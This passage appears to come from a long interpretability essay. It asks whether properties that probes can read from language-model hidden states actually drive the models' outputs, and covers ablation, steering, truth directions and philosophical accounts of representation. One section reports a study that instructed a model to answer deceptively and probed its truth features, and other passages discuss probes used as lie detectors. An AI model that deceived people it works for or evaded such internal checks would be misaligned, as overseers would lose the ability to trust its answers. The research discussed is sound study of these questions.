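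Whether a language model uses a property also depends on the task, because the model has many possible outputs. A number in the embedding that is irrelevant to size may help the model predict whether "breathes" can come next.

### Removing, adding and swapping

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, points out that each layer adds its results to the incoming vector. An edit at one layer therefore reaches every later layer unless something in between cancels it.

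To remove a direction u of length 1, one subtracts the hidden state's projection onto it:

h′ = h − (h · u) u

If the model needs the property for a task, its answers should get worse. To add a direction, which researchers call steering, one chooses a strength λ and computes

h′ = h + λu

Pushing "mouse" towards "big" should then make the model more likely to call it big, and pushing "whale" the other way should make the model less likely to call it big. We can swap states by running the model on two inputs and copying a hidden state, or only its component along u, from one run into the other. Copying the state of "whale" into the run for "mouse" makes the small network answer "big". But this copies both a and s, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. Swapping the states of "whale" and "ship", which differ only in a, changes nothing.

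All three methods can make an unused property look important. Suppose a researcher trains the probe for living things on "whale" and "spoon" alone. Size and life agree in both examples, so the probe gives both entries equal weight, and its direction is (1, 1)/√2. Removing that direction turns "whale" into (0, 0) and lowers its margin from 2 to 0, as if the network judged size by whether a thing is alive. A common control is to remove a random direction, but this only measures how much damage a comparable removal does and can't detect that the chosen direction contained a second property.

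Removing a direction also sets the projection onto it to zero, which may not be a neutral value. If true statements project to 7 and false ones to 5, setting both to 0 erases the difference but also moves every statement far below the value for false ones. Replacing each projection with the average, 6, avoids this.

Steering along one direction can also change the readings along others. Adding λu changes the reading along any other direction v of length 1 by λ(u · v), which is λ times the cosine between u and v. The probes for six moral concerns in Reblitz-Richardson's study had an average cosine of 0.26 with one another, so a push of 1 along one concern would change the reading for another by about 0.26 on average. A very strong push can also take the hidden state outside the range the model produces on its own, where its output is weak evidence of how it normally works.

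The opposite error is to miss a property that the model uses. Removing size at one word and one layer leaves any copies at other words, which later layers can retrieve through attention. The answer may then stay the same even if the model normally relies on the copy that the researcher removed, so an unchanged answer shows only that the model can do without that copy.

### Properties that a task does not need

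Probes can also detect information that a network did not need for its training task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. A probe could still tell past from present tense in new sentences. For one type of network, the probe's accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 82.9% when the network was trained on the same number of sentences in mixed tenses. The results were similar for singular and plural subjects and objects.

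Most of this came from the GloVe vectors the networks started with. On the full training data, starting from random vectors instead lowered the probe's accuracy on tense from 82.5% to 61.4%. But the past-tense version still reached 63.1% from a random start, compared with 50% for guessing.

A property that training doesn't reward can still affect the output. A network that never had to compare tenses may respond arbitrarily to a present-tense verb, because training didn't discourage this. The experiment shows that a probe can succeed on a property irrelevant to the task, but editing that property might still change the answers.

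Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task from strings of letters, in which one string "follows" from another if both begin with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect whether the c was present well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Networks with larger hidden states retained this information better, while their accuracy on the task hardly changed. Irrelevant information may therefore survive partly because the vector has spare capacity, which language models have in abundance.

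They concluded that if a network performs just as well after a property is removed, it did not need that property, but that a drop in accuracy does not prove the property important. Anyone who removes information from a model has to account for this when interpreting a drop in accuracy.

### Erasing grammar from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses six grammatical and related properties by removing each from its hidden states. Removing one direction is rarely enough, because a new probe may find the property along another. They therefore trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used, trained another on what was left, and continued until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the altered hidden states of its top layer. As a control, they removed the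 same number of random directions.

The table gives results for words that BERT could see in its input. Before any removal, it got 94% of them right.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Share of most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 labels) | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
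| Part of speech (12 labels) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes identified the start and end of phrases well, but removing this information did no harm to the output. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal was close to zero. Six properties are too few to establish that the two are unrelated, but the phrase-boundary result shows that a decodable property need not matter to the output. Phrase boundaries may still matter earlier in the network. In a version of the experiment where BERT had to guess a hidden word from its context, removing information about the ends of phrases hurt most at layer 6.

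Elazar and colleagues' control only weakly supports their claim that grammatical relations are among the properties that matter. Removing grammatical relations took out 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing that many at random did almost as much damage. When the word was hidden, both kinds of removal left an accuracy of 4.7%, so that result doesn't show that grammatical relations in particular matter.

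The evidence for part of speech is much better, mainly because the errors match the information the team removed. With the word hidden, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. BERT predicted "rotate" where it had previously predicted "and", and "final" where it had predicted "a". It predicted a noun or verb for 3,982 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, up from 200. General damage would also lower accuracy, but it would be unlikely to produce this particular confusion.

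When the team instead removed part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. The later layers had largely restored the property, probably from traces that a linear probe misses. For hidden words, removal did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes could read part of speech accurately only towards the top, which matters when choosing a layer to read.

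### Truth directions that change answers

The best-known positive case is *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). Marks and Tegmark found a direction that separates true statements from false ones, then altered the hidden states along it while the model was judging a statement. The edits made the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This is stronger evidence than a loss of accuracy, because both changes are what we would expect if the direction represented truth.

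They found that mass-mean probing, their name for taking the difference between the mean representations of true and false statements, identified truth directions better than other linear probes.

An invented example shows why a cruder method might work better. Let the hidden state be (t + n, n), where t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and n is 1 for familiar topics and −1 for obscure ones. A probe with weights (1, −1) reads truth perfectly, because n cancels out. If familiar topics are equally common among true and false statements, the difference between the averages is (2, 0). Now suppose the model's margin for "True" over "False" is the sum of the two entries:

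(t + n) + n = t + 2n

This model uses truth, since changing t from −1 to 1 raises the margin by 2. Adding (2, 0) to the representation has the same effect. But adding any multiple of the probe's weights, (1, −1), leaves the sum of the coordinates, and so the margin, unchanged, as does removing that direction. A researcher who edited only along the probe's weights would wrongly conclude that the model ignores truth, because a direction that reads a concept perfectly can be useless for steering.

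Even if changing a direction changes the model's answers, that doesn't show what the direction represents. True statements are usually also more likely to appear in text than false ones, so changing a direction that represents plausibility might change many of the same answers.

### Which of the probe's features matter

A truth direction is a mixture of many smaller features, and the model may use only some of them. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tried to separate these features in Gemma 2 9B. They instructed the model to answer deceptively and had it reply True or False to factual statements. A truth direction that Bürger and colleagues introduced in 2024 separated true from false statements at layer 20 with an AUC of 0.98.

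To split the hidden state into features, the team used a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of learned vectors dᵢ, here 16,384 of them, with only a few active at once:

h ≈ Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i. A probe with weights w outputs roughly Σ fᵢ (w · dᵢ), so each feature contributes separately. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by how closely their directions dᵢ align with w, and again by how much a tiny change in fᵢ would move the margin between True and False. The two top-200 lists shared 22 features, compared with 2.4 expected by chance. They then subtracted small sets of features and counted how many answers changed.

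| What they removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% | not given |
| 16 features chosen by alignment and strength together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 features high on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| 16 features to which the margin is most sensitive | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

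The features most aligned with the probe moved its output three times as much as the features on both lists did, but changed half as many answers. So a probe's weights alone are a poor guide to which features drive the model. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that the probe still contains information about what the model uses. In the table, features chosen for their contribution to the probe's output, which depends on their strength as well as their alignment, changed nearly as many answers as the whole direction.

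The features on both lists also had an advantage because the team had selected them partly for their effect on the margin that decides the answer. When the team chose features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed. Removing features on both lists changed 12.2% of the answers, compared with 8.5% for removing the same number of features that only the probe weights heavily.

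It is less clear that the removed features carry truth. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from True to False and only 4 from False to True. Tiwari and colleagues take this consistency as a sign of causal control. But the model had answered True to 710 of the 800 before the edit, and anything that lowers the score for "True" on every statement would produce the same pattern. If the edit had removed information about truth, the margins of true and false statements should have moved closer together, and we can't tell whether they did from counts of changed answers.

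Removing more features did not always change more answers. The share of answers that changed rose to 31% when the team had removed 96 shared features, then fell to 10% when it had removed all 126, because removing the last 30 pushed the margin the other way. A large edit can therefore have little overall effect even when it combines strong effects, because those effects can cancel out.

### From readable to usable during training

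If models represent properties before they use them, a gap between the two should appear during training. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, looked for this gap in Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints (versions saved during training). The study covers six model sizes from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, eight checkpoints of each from step 1,000 to 143,000, and four kinds of templated task. For every combination, Xun measured the AUC of a probe, the AUC of the model's logit margin, and how much adding the probe's direction changed that margin compared with adding random directions of the same length.

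The probe had an AUC of at least 0.99 in every model from step 1,000 onwards. The margin developed much later, and in the largest model its AUC rose from 0.52 to 0.91 over the whole of training. Steering did almost nothing. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and version, its effect was within two standard deviations of the average for random directions. Chance alone would put about two of the 48 outside that range. Four of the five effects outside it were the opposite of what was intended, all within the first 2,000 steps. The one helpful effect, in the largest model at step 8,000, had disappeared by the next version.

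The paper's subtitle states that representations "Become Readable Before They Become Causal". The data support the first half, but hardly any of these representations became causal, so the study can't show when that happens. It also doesn't show that the models never use the property. By the end of training, the largest model's margin ranked the answers well, so the information must have reached the output by some route. Xun edited along the probe's own direction, which may be a poor one for steering even if the model uses the property, as in the example with truth and familiarity. The measurements were also coarse in the big models. The largest effect of steering anywhere was 0.016, while a typical random edit moved the margin by 0.029 in the second-largest model and 0.033 in the largest. And a probe that is nearly perfect so early may only detect words in the templates. Comparison with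 an untrained network would have helped to check this, but the earliest version Xun tested already had 1,000 steps of training.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured sensitivity without making edits. During training, the loss (the model's average prediction error) falls for many reasons at once, so its curve doesn't show when a model is learning a given concept. The team computed the loss gradient g for each hidden state, which is the direction in which a tiny change would raise the loss fastest. They then asked how much of it lies in the subspace U spanned by a probe's directions:

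share = Σ |Uᵀg|² / Σ |g|²

Suppose a probe for part of speech uses 15 of 1,024 directions. A random subspace of that size would capture about 1.5% of the squared gradient. If the probe's subspace captures 6% and the subspace of a control probe with random labels captures 3%, the ratio between them is 2. Wang and colleagues call the base-2 logarithm of this ratio Concept Energy, which is 1 in this example.

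Concept Energy first peaked before a probe's accuracy rose most steeply for 11 of 12 lexical, grammatical and semantic properties in the smaller of two Pythia models, and for 9 of 12 in the larger. This order depends on which point in the Concept Energy curve is used. The counts fall to 8 and 7 if the highest peak is used instead of the first, and to 4 in both models if the point at which half the total has accumulated is used. In about 45% of the single-layer curves, Concept Energy peaked more than once, often long after the probe's accuracy had levelled off.

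Two of the comparisons also help show whether the models use what probes can read. The models' predictions were closest to plain word frequencies at training step 256 in the smaller model and step 128 in the larger. The predictions then moved away from these frequencies, but probes could still read word frequency just as well. The models might have stopped relying on frequency or begun to combine it with context. The probe for subject-verb agreement improved fastest around step 300, while the smaller model's own preference for grammatical sentences improved fastest around step 1,400. The model's behavior therefore lagged behind what researchers could read, as in Xun's results. Wang and colleagues warn against citing Concept Energy as evidence that a model uses a concept. A gradient measures how a tiny change affects the loss, but a concept may influence an answer only when the change is large.

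### What a model can report

A model might use information that it can't put into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) therefore ask which of its internal contents a model can report and reason with. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) describes their main tool, the Jacobian lens, which estimates a hidden state's average effect on the model's eventual output across many contexts. The lens picks out concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize".

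A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, each giving the change in one output per small change in one input. In the network that judges size, the derivatives of the margin are 2 for s and 0 for a. A method based on these derivatives would find size but not life, although a probe reads both perfectly. Unlike a probe, such a method takes the later weights into account from the start.

An averaged lens could miss content whose effect reverses with context. In the earlier film reviews, the verdict was a × c, where a represents "good" or "bad" and c represents whether "not" is present. The derivative of a × c with respect to a is c, which is 1 in half of the sentences and −1 in the other half, so it averages to 0 even though a affects the verdict in every sentence.

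Gurnee and colleagues argue that the contents they find work like a global workspace, a proposed arrangement in the brain that makes a small part of its activity available for report and deliberate reasoning while the rest runs automatically. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts planning where to go shopping, which a person can describe, with adjusting one's posture, which usually goes unnoticed. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache place the reportable contents in a band of middle layers. Their commentary discusses the findings but does not independently replicate them. They wrote it after several exchanges with one of the researchers, while the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions.

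The lens selects contents for their effect on what the model writes later, so we should expect the model to be able to report them. The claim that the model also reasons with them is more informative, because the selection doesn't guarantee it. Contents that the lens leaves out are harder to interpret, because later layers might ignore them or might use them for automatic steps that the model never puts into words.

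### How often, and for which concepts

Nobody yet knows what share of decodable properties drives a model's behaviour. Researchers have tested only a few properties, which they chose for their own reasons, and have defined an effect in different ways. The share also varies with the kind of property.

The evidence is most specific for part of speech, because removing it from BERT produced the expected errors. Removing information about names also had more effect than removing random directions. Phrase boundaries could be read from the representation but did not affect the top layer's output. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, editing the representation of truth changed answers from true to false and from false to true. In Gemma 2 9B, one direction separated true from false almost perfectly, but removing it left more than four in five answers unchanged. In Pythia, steering along equally readable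 directions had almost no reliable effect.

None of these experiments tested everyday conceptual knowledge, such as how big or dangerous an animal is, or abstract concepts such as ambition and fairness. Kozlowski and Boutyline's test with shifted hidden states comes closest. A convincing test for size would shift the representation of "mouse" towards "big" in steps and measure the margin between "bigger" and "smaller" when the model compares a mouse with other animals. The margin should rise with each step and fall when the shift is reversed, while shifts of the same length in random directions should barely change it. Judgements of how dangerous or friendly a mouse is should change much less than judgements of its size. Swapping only the size components of "mouse" and "whale" should also swap the model's answers about their sizes.

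## When readable structure counts as the model's own knowledge

Suppose swapping the size components of "mouse" and "whale" swapped the model's answers. People could still disagree about whether the model has a concept of size, because they disagree about what it takes to have a concept.

### Behaviour or internal structure

On the behavioural view, having a concept of size means being able to use it, for example to sort animals by size, infer that a whale won't fit in a bathtub, and answer questions about which animal is bigger. Internal states are at most the cause of these abilities. Decision theorists such as Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage derived people's beliefs from their choices, and the philosopher Donald Davidson derived them from what people say and do. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue for looking inside language models,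 but concede that people long explained one another's beliefs very successfully with little access to each other's internal states.

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) discusses Murray Shanahan's sceptical argument that a language model contains knowledge only as an encyclopedia does. Nobody literally means that Wikipedia knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Shanahan thinks a model can't be sensitive to truth because it only models which words follow which. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the model achieves it. Evolution rewards reproduction, yet people track the truth about many things. Their reply answers the claim that a language model can't have beliefs, but the encyclopedia comparison still fits any information that a model stores and never uses.

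On the representational view, a system can hold a concept that it fails to express, so its internal structure can correct a misleading impression given by its behaviour. An actor playing a fool may say that Rome is in France without believing it. A behaviourist can answer that the actor gets it right offstage, so enough behaviour does reveal the knowledge. The two views differ only over structure that no practical amount of questioning brings out, such as the obscure facts in *Inside-Out*.

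*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) links probes to a philosophical tradition in which to represent something is to carry information about it, as smoke does about fire. This standard poses no special barrier to language models representing the world, but it is much too easy to meet, since the vectors of an untrained network can carry all the information in a text.

Herrmann and Levinstein prefer internal evidence partly because a language model's beliefs are hard to test with bets. We can learn which of two events a person thinks is more likely by offering them a dollar if the event they pick happens, but a language model can't collect the dollar and may not care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein also considered a model's behaviour too limited to reveal stable beliefs. That argument was more convincing in 2024 than it is now that models carry out long tasks with software. However, researchers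 can still examine and edit an open model's hidden states far more precisely than they can examine and edit a brain.

### What a representation has to do

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) takes three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and turns each into an experiment. She treats them as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete definition.

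The information condition requires that a probe can predict the property from the hidden states of new inputs.

The use condition requires an edit that makes the property harder to read while leaving everything else alone. Let h be a hidden state, a(h) the edited state, and H(g(h)) the uncertainty of a probe g about the property. The edit must satisfy

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

for every successful probe g that could plausibly resemble the way later layers read the property. Probes for other properties should give nearly the same output as before. The model's performance must then get worse in the way we would expect. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If we remove the information about singular and plural, the two should become about equally likely. A change to 99% "was" and 1% "were" would also be damage, but it wouldn't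 show that the model had used the information. As Harding points out, repeatedly removing probe directions, as Elazar and colleagues did with BERT, does nothing to protect other properties.

The misrepresentation condition requires that a hidden state can represent the property incorrectly. Harding imagines that BERT labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical because its hidden state represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, editing the hidden state so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun should make BERT more likely to label the sentence grammatical.

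*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a general theory should not follow Harding in defining representation relative to a task, and that it doesn't need a separate condition for misrepresentation. Herrmann and Levinstein also find the condition redundant for truth, because anything that marks sentences as true or false can mark one wrongly. A definition may not need the condition, but testing for misrepresentation by editing the model is still worthwhile, because few edits will repair a particular mistake, while many kinds of damage can make a model worse.

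For beliefs, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** The reading should mostly be right about things we expect the model to know.
- **Coherence.** It should respect logic and stay the same when a sentence is rephrased. If "Paris is in France" reads as true, "Paris is not in France" should read as false.
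- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading should work across subjects.
- **Use.** The model should draw on the representation, in the way one draws on a belief, when it produces text.

They admit that uniformity is a pragmatic requirement. A model might track truth separately for cities and for numbers. It would still have beliefs in some sense, but we couldn't read them in areas where we don't already know the answers.

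### The conditions applied to a size direction

Take a direction that runs from small to big animals. The table combines Harding's conditions with those of Herrmann and Levinstein.

| Condition | What it requires of the size direction | Study that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Information, accuracy | Animals' positions match their real sizes | Projection or probe |
| Coherence | "The whale is bigger than the mouse" and "the mouse is smaller than the whale" get the same reading, and their denials the opposite one | Probe on whole sentences |
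| Uniformity | The same direction also orders ships and cities | Projection or probe, tested on new categories |
| Use | Shifting an animal changes answers about its size and leaves others alone | Edits to hidden states |
| Misrepresentation | Moving a misplaced animal to its correct position repairs a wrong answer | Edits to hidden states where the model errs |

Projecting single words onto a line always puts them in a consistent order. Each animal has one position, so if the whale is above the dog and the dog is above the mouse, the whale must be above the mouse. This is true even of a random direction, so the consistency comes from the method of measurement. Only sentences can test coherence, because the model has to combine the animals with words such as "smaller" and "not".

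For misrepresentation, suppose a model outputs that a capybara is smaller than a cat. If "capybara" is below "cat" on the line, moving it above should correct the answer. If it is already above, the mistake comes from somewhere else, and the reading is more accurate than the answer.

Nobody appears to have run all five tests on a single size direction, and similarity scores between models don't cover any of the five. Prompting tests the model's answers, which is enough for a behaviourist, but it can't show which internal state produced them.

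### Truth probes and the word "not"

Researchers have tested coherence most thoroughly for truth. Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones using a model's hidden states. The probes had high accuracy on topics left out of training, but the statements contained few negations. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probes for LLaMA 30B, a Meta model with 60 layers, and tested them on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%.

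| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

A probe that scored 82% on the plain facts and ignored "not" would score about 18% on the negated ones. The actual scores lie between 18% and chance, so the probes seem to have ignored the negation much of the time. The last column is more damaging because those probes had trained on the plain facts themselves and on 550 negated statements about companies, and they still did little better than chance.

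The probes had not learned a coherent representation of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that many other properties coincide with truth on a set of undisputed statements, such as being commonly believed, or being true and containing no negation. The probes' failure is weaker evidence that the model itself has no such representation, since they examined only three of the last nine layers.

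*Truth is Universal*, the source of the truth direction that Tiwari and colleagues later edited in Gemma 2 9B, offers an explanation. *Truth is Universal* (2024) finds a general direction G, which points from false to true for all statements, and a second direction P, which points from false to true for plain statements and from true to false for negated ones. In a simplified form, let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The hidden state is then

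h = t G + t p P

For plain statements p is 1, so the difference between the averages for true and false statements runs along G + P. If G and P are at right angles, a probe with those weights gives any statement the score

h · (G + P) = t (|G|² + p |P|²)

When |G|² = 1 and |P|² = 4, plain statements score 5t and negated statements score −3t. The probe therefore ranks the negated statements in reverse order, although G alone would rank them correctly.

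The product t p equals 1 when the sentence would be true without its "not". P therefore reflects whether the earth orbits the sun, with or without a "not" in the sentence. To work out whether the sentence itself is true, the model has to combine this fact with the negation, as it must combine "not" with "good" in a film review. This may take several layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on statements without negation were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4. On negated statements, their AUC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, but they worked well in the middle layers.

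### What later probes achieved

*Truth is Universal* reports that a classifier built on both directions distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy. The method needs negated statements to find the two directions, so these results don't show that a probe trained only on affirmative statements will work on negated ones.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, ran that harder test on eight Llama models and six topics, using the layer that best separated true from false statements. Probes trained on plain statements failed on negated ones for all six topics in Llama 2 7B, but succeeded on four in Llama 3.1 8B and all six in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. They attribute the inconsistency to the weaker models rather than to the probes. Failed transfer alone doesn't establish this, because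 the probe in the derivation above fails even though the hidden state contains a perfectly consistent truth direction.

They also count any AUC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low threshold. If success on each topic were a coin toss, at least four of six would succeed about a third of the time. They use the same threshold to conclude that probes trained on single statements also work on pairs joined by "and" or "or". If all four combinations of true and false are equally common, a probe that detects only whether the second statement is true has an AUC of 0.83.

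*Represented but misread* (2026) seems to offer the kind of case that would support the representational view. It measures, in standard deviations, how well a probe or the model's answers separate true statements from false ones. A negative score means that false statements rank above true ones. On negated statements about cities and countries, a probe scored 4.54 in the base version of Apertus 1.5 8B, but the model's own answers scored −0.88. After fine-tuning on example responses, the answers also scored 4.54.

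However, if every statement is negated, each one is true exactly when the city and the country don't belong together. A probe trained only on such statements could have read the association and reversed it. Levinstein and Herrmann give a similar example of an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. Someone who bets against him can make accurate forecasts from his advice, but those forecasts aren't his beliefs. Results from a probe trained on plain statements support the suspicion that the association was merely reversed. In the base model, that probe scored −1.43 on negated statements, so the general truth direction there didn't reflect the "not". After fine-tuning, it scored 3.05, so the hidden states had changed as well as the answers. The base model may therefore never have computed whether the negated statements were true.

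Studies also disagree about whether a single truth direction works across tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that directions separating a model's correct answers from its mistakes don't transfer from one task to another. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on plain factual statements did transfer to question answering. The studies used different training material, so they can both be right, but a claim to have found a model's single truth direction needs to be tested on several tasks.

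### Why similar models don't settle the content

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor to challenge some researchers' view that agreement between models is a sign that their embeddings represent reality. Suppose dogs trigger a certain brain state, but a horse in poor light triggers it too. We want to say that the state represents a dog and that the horse caused an error. But if the state represents whatever triggers it, it represents "dog, or horse in poor light", and there was no error. We can't determine which description is right from a correlation between the state and the world, or from finding a similar state in another system.

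The same is true of a size direction, since size, weight and strength mostly rise together in animals. Similarity scores also can't show which end of the direction means "big", because reversing the sign of the size coordinate in one model doesn't change them.

One influential answer is that a state's content depends on its function, so a state represents what it evolved to help the organism respond to. Davidson objected by imagining a creature that lightning accidentally creates in a swamp, identical to a person in every molecule. Its states would represent nothing on this theory, because it has no evolutionary history. Language models have no such history either. Landau and Keren favour Nicholas Shea's version of the theory, in which learning and feedback can also give a state its function. To say what a state in a model represents, we would then have to find out how it contributes to success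 and failure at a task, and which later parts of the model use it.

Landau and Keren also cite Gröger and colleagues' correction for chance as a sign that the puzzle has practical consequences. I don't think the correction supports their claim much, because the puzzle would remain even if two models agreed perfectly and none of that agreement were due to chance.

Experiments on how the model uses a structure can narrow down what the structure represents. A hippopotamus is heavier than a giraffe but much shorter, so edits that change answers about weight but not height would be evidence that the structure doesn't represent size in general. Harding accepts that sometimes no edit may be able to change one property without changing the other. There may then be no fact about which of them the model represents, and she says that her conditions do little to settle such cases.

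### Whose concepts are the labels?

A probe can only find what its labels describe, and the model may divide the world differently. Let s be an animal's size and f its fierceness. Imagine a model that has no separate number for either, but stores m = s + f, roughly how menacing the animal is, and c = s − f, how big and gentle it is. A linear probe trained on sizes will learn to compute

(m + c) / 2 = s

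and will read size perfectly. If later layers only ever use m and c separately, size is our way of describing the model and not one of the quantities it works with. Harding allows for such "alien" properties and suggests controlling for them too, but researchers first have to discover them.

An alternative is to search for a concept by its logical relations instead of by labelled examples. Burns and colleagues did this for truth in 2022, with pairs made of a statement and its negation. If a probe gives them the probabilities p₊ and p₋, training minimizes

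(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one, and the second stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement. Burns and colleagues trained the probe without labels for which statement is true, and it often reached more than 80% accuracy.

When Levinstein and Herrmann applied the method to plain and negated facts in LLaMA 30B, the probes met the requirement almost perfectly but were right only 50 to 57% of the time. They had learned to detect "not", and at layer 56 they gave plain statements an average of 0.99 and negated ones 0.01. Burns and colleagues had foreseen this and adjusted the vectors to prevent it, but here the adjustment didn't work. A better adjustment might work, but a probe could still satisfy the formula by tracking a property other than truth, such as "true and commonly believed", because the probabilities of that property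 and its denial also add up to one.

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hänni proposes adding relations until the unwanted candidates no longer fit. For example, a truth feature should also respect "and", "or" and the rules of inference, which would rule out a detector for "not". A feature that tracks truth in some imaginary world would still fit, because truth there obeys the same logic as truth in ours.

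For size, relations such as "if a is bigger than b, then b is not bigger than a" don't narrow the search, since every direction satisfies them. The search would need links to other concepts, such as the fact that if one thing fits inside another, it is smaller. Hänni's approach allows for several concepts at once, but when the post appeared, nobody had run the experiments it suggests.

Sparse autoencoders, like the one Tiwari and colleagues used, make even fewer assumptions, because nobody specifies the concepts or their relations in advance. Someone still has to work out which of the thousands of resulting features, if any, concerns size. People usually do this by looking at the texts in which a feature is active and finding a human word for what they have in common.
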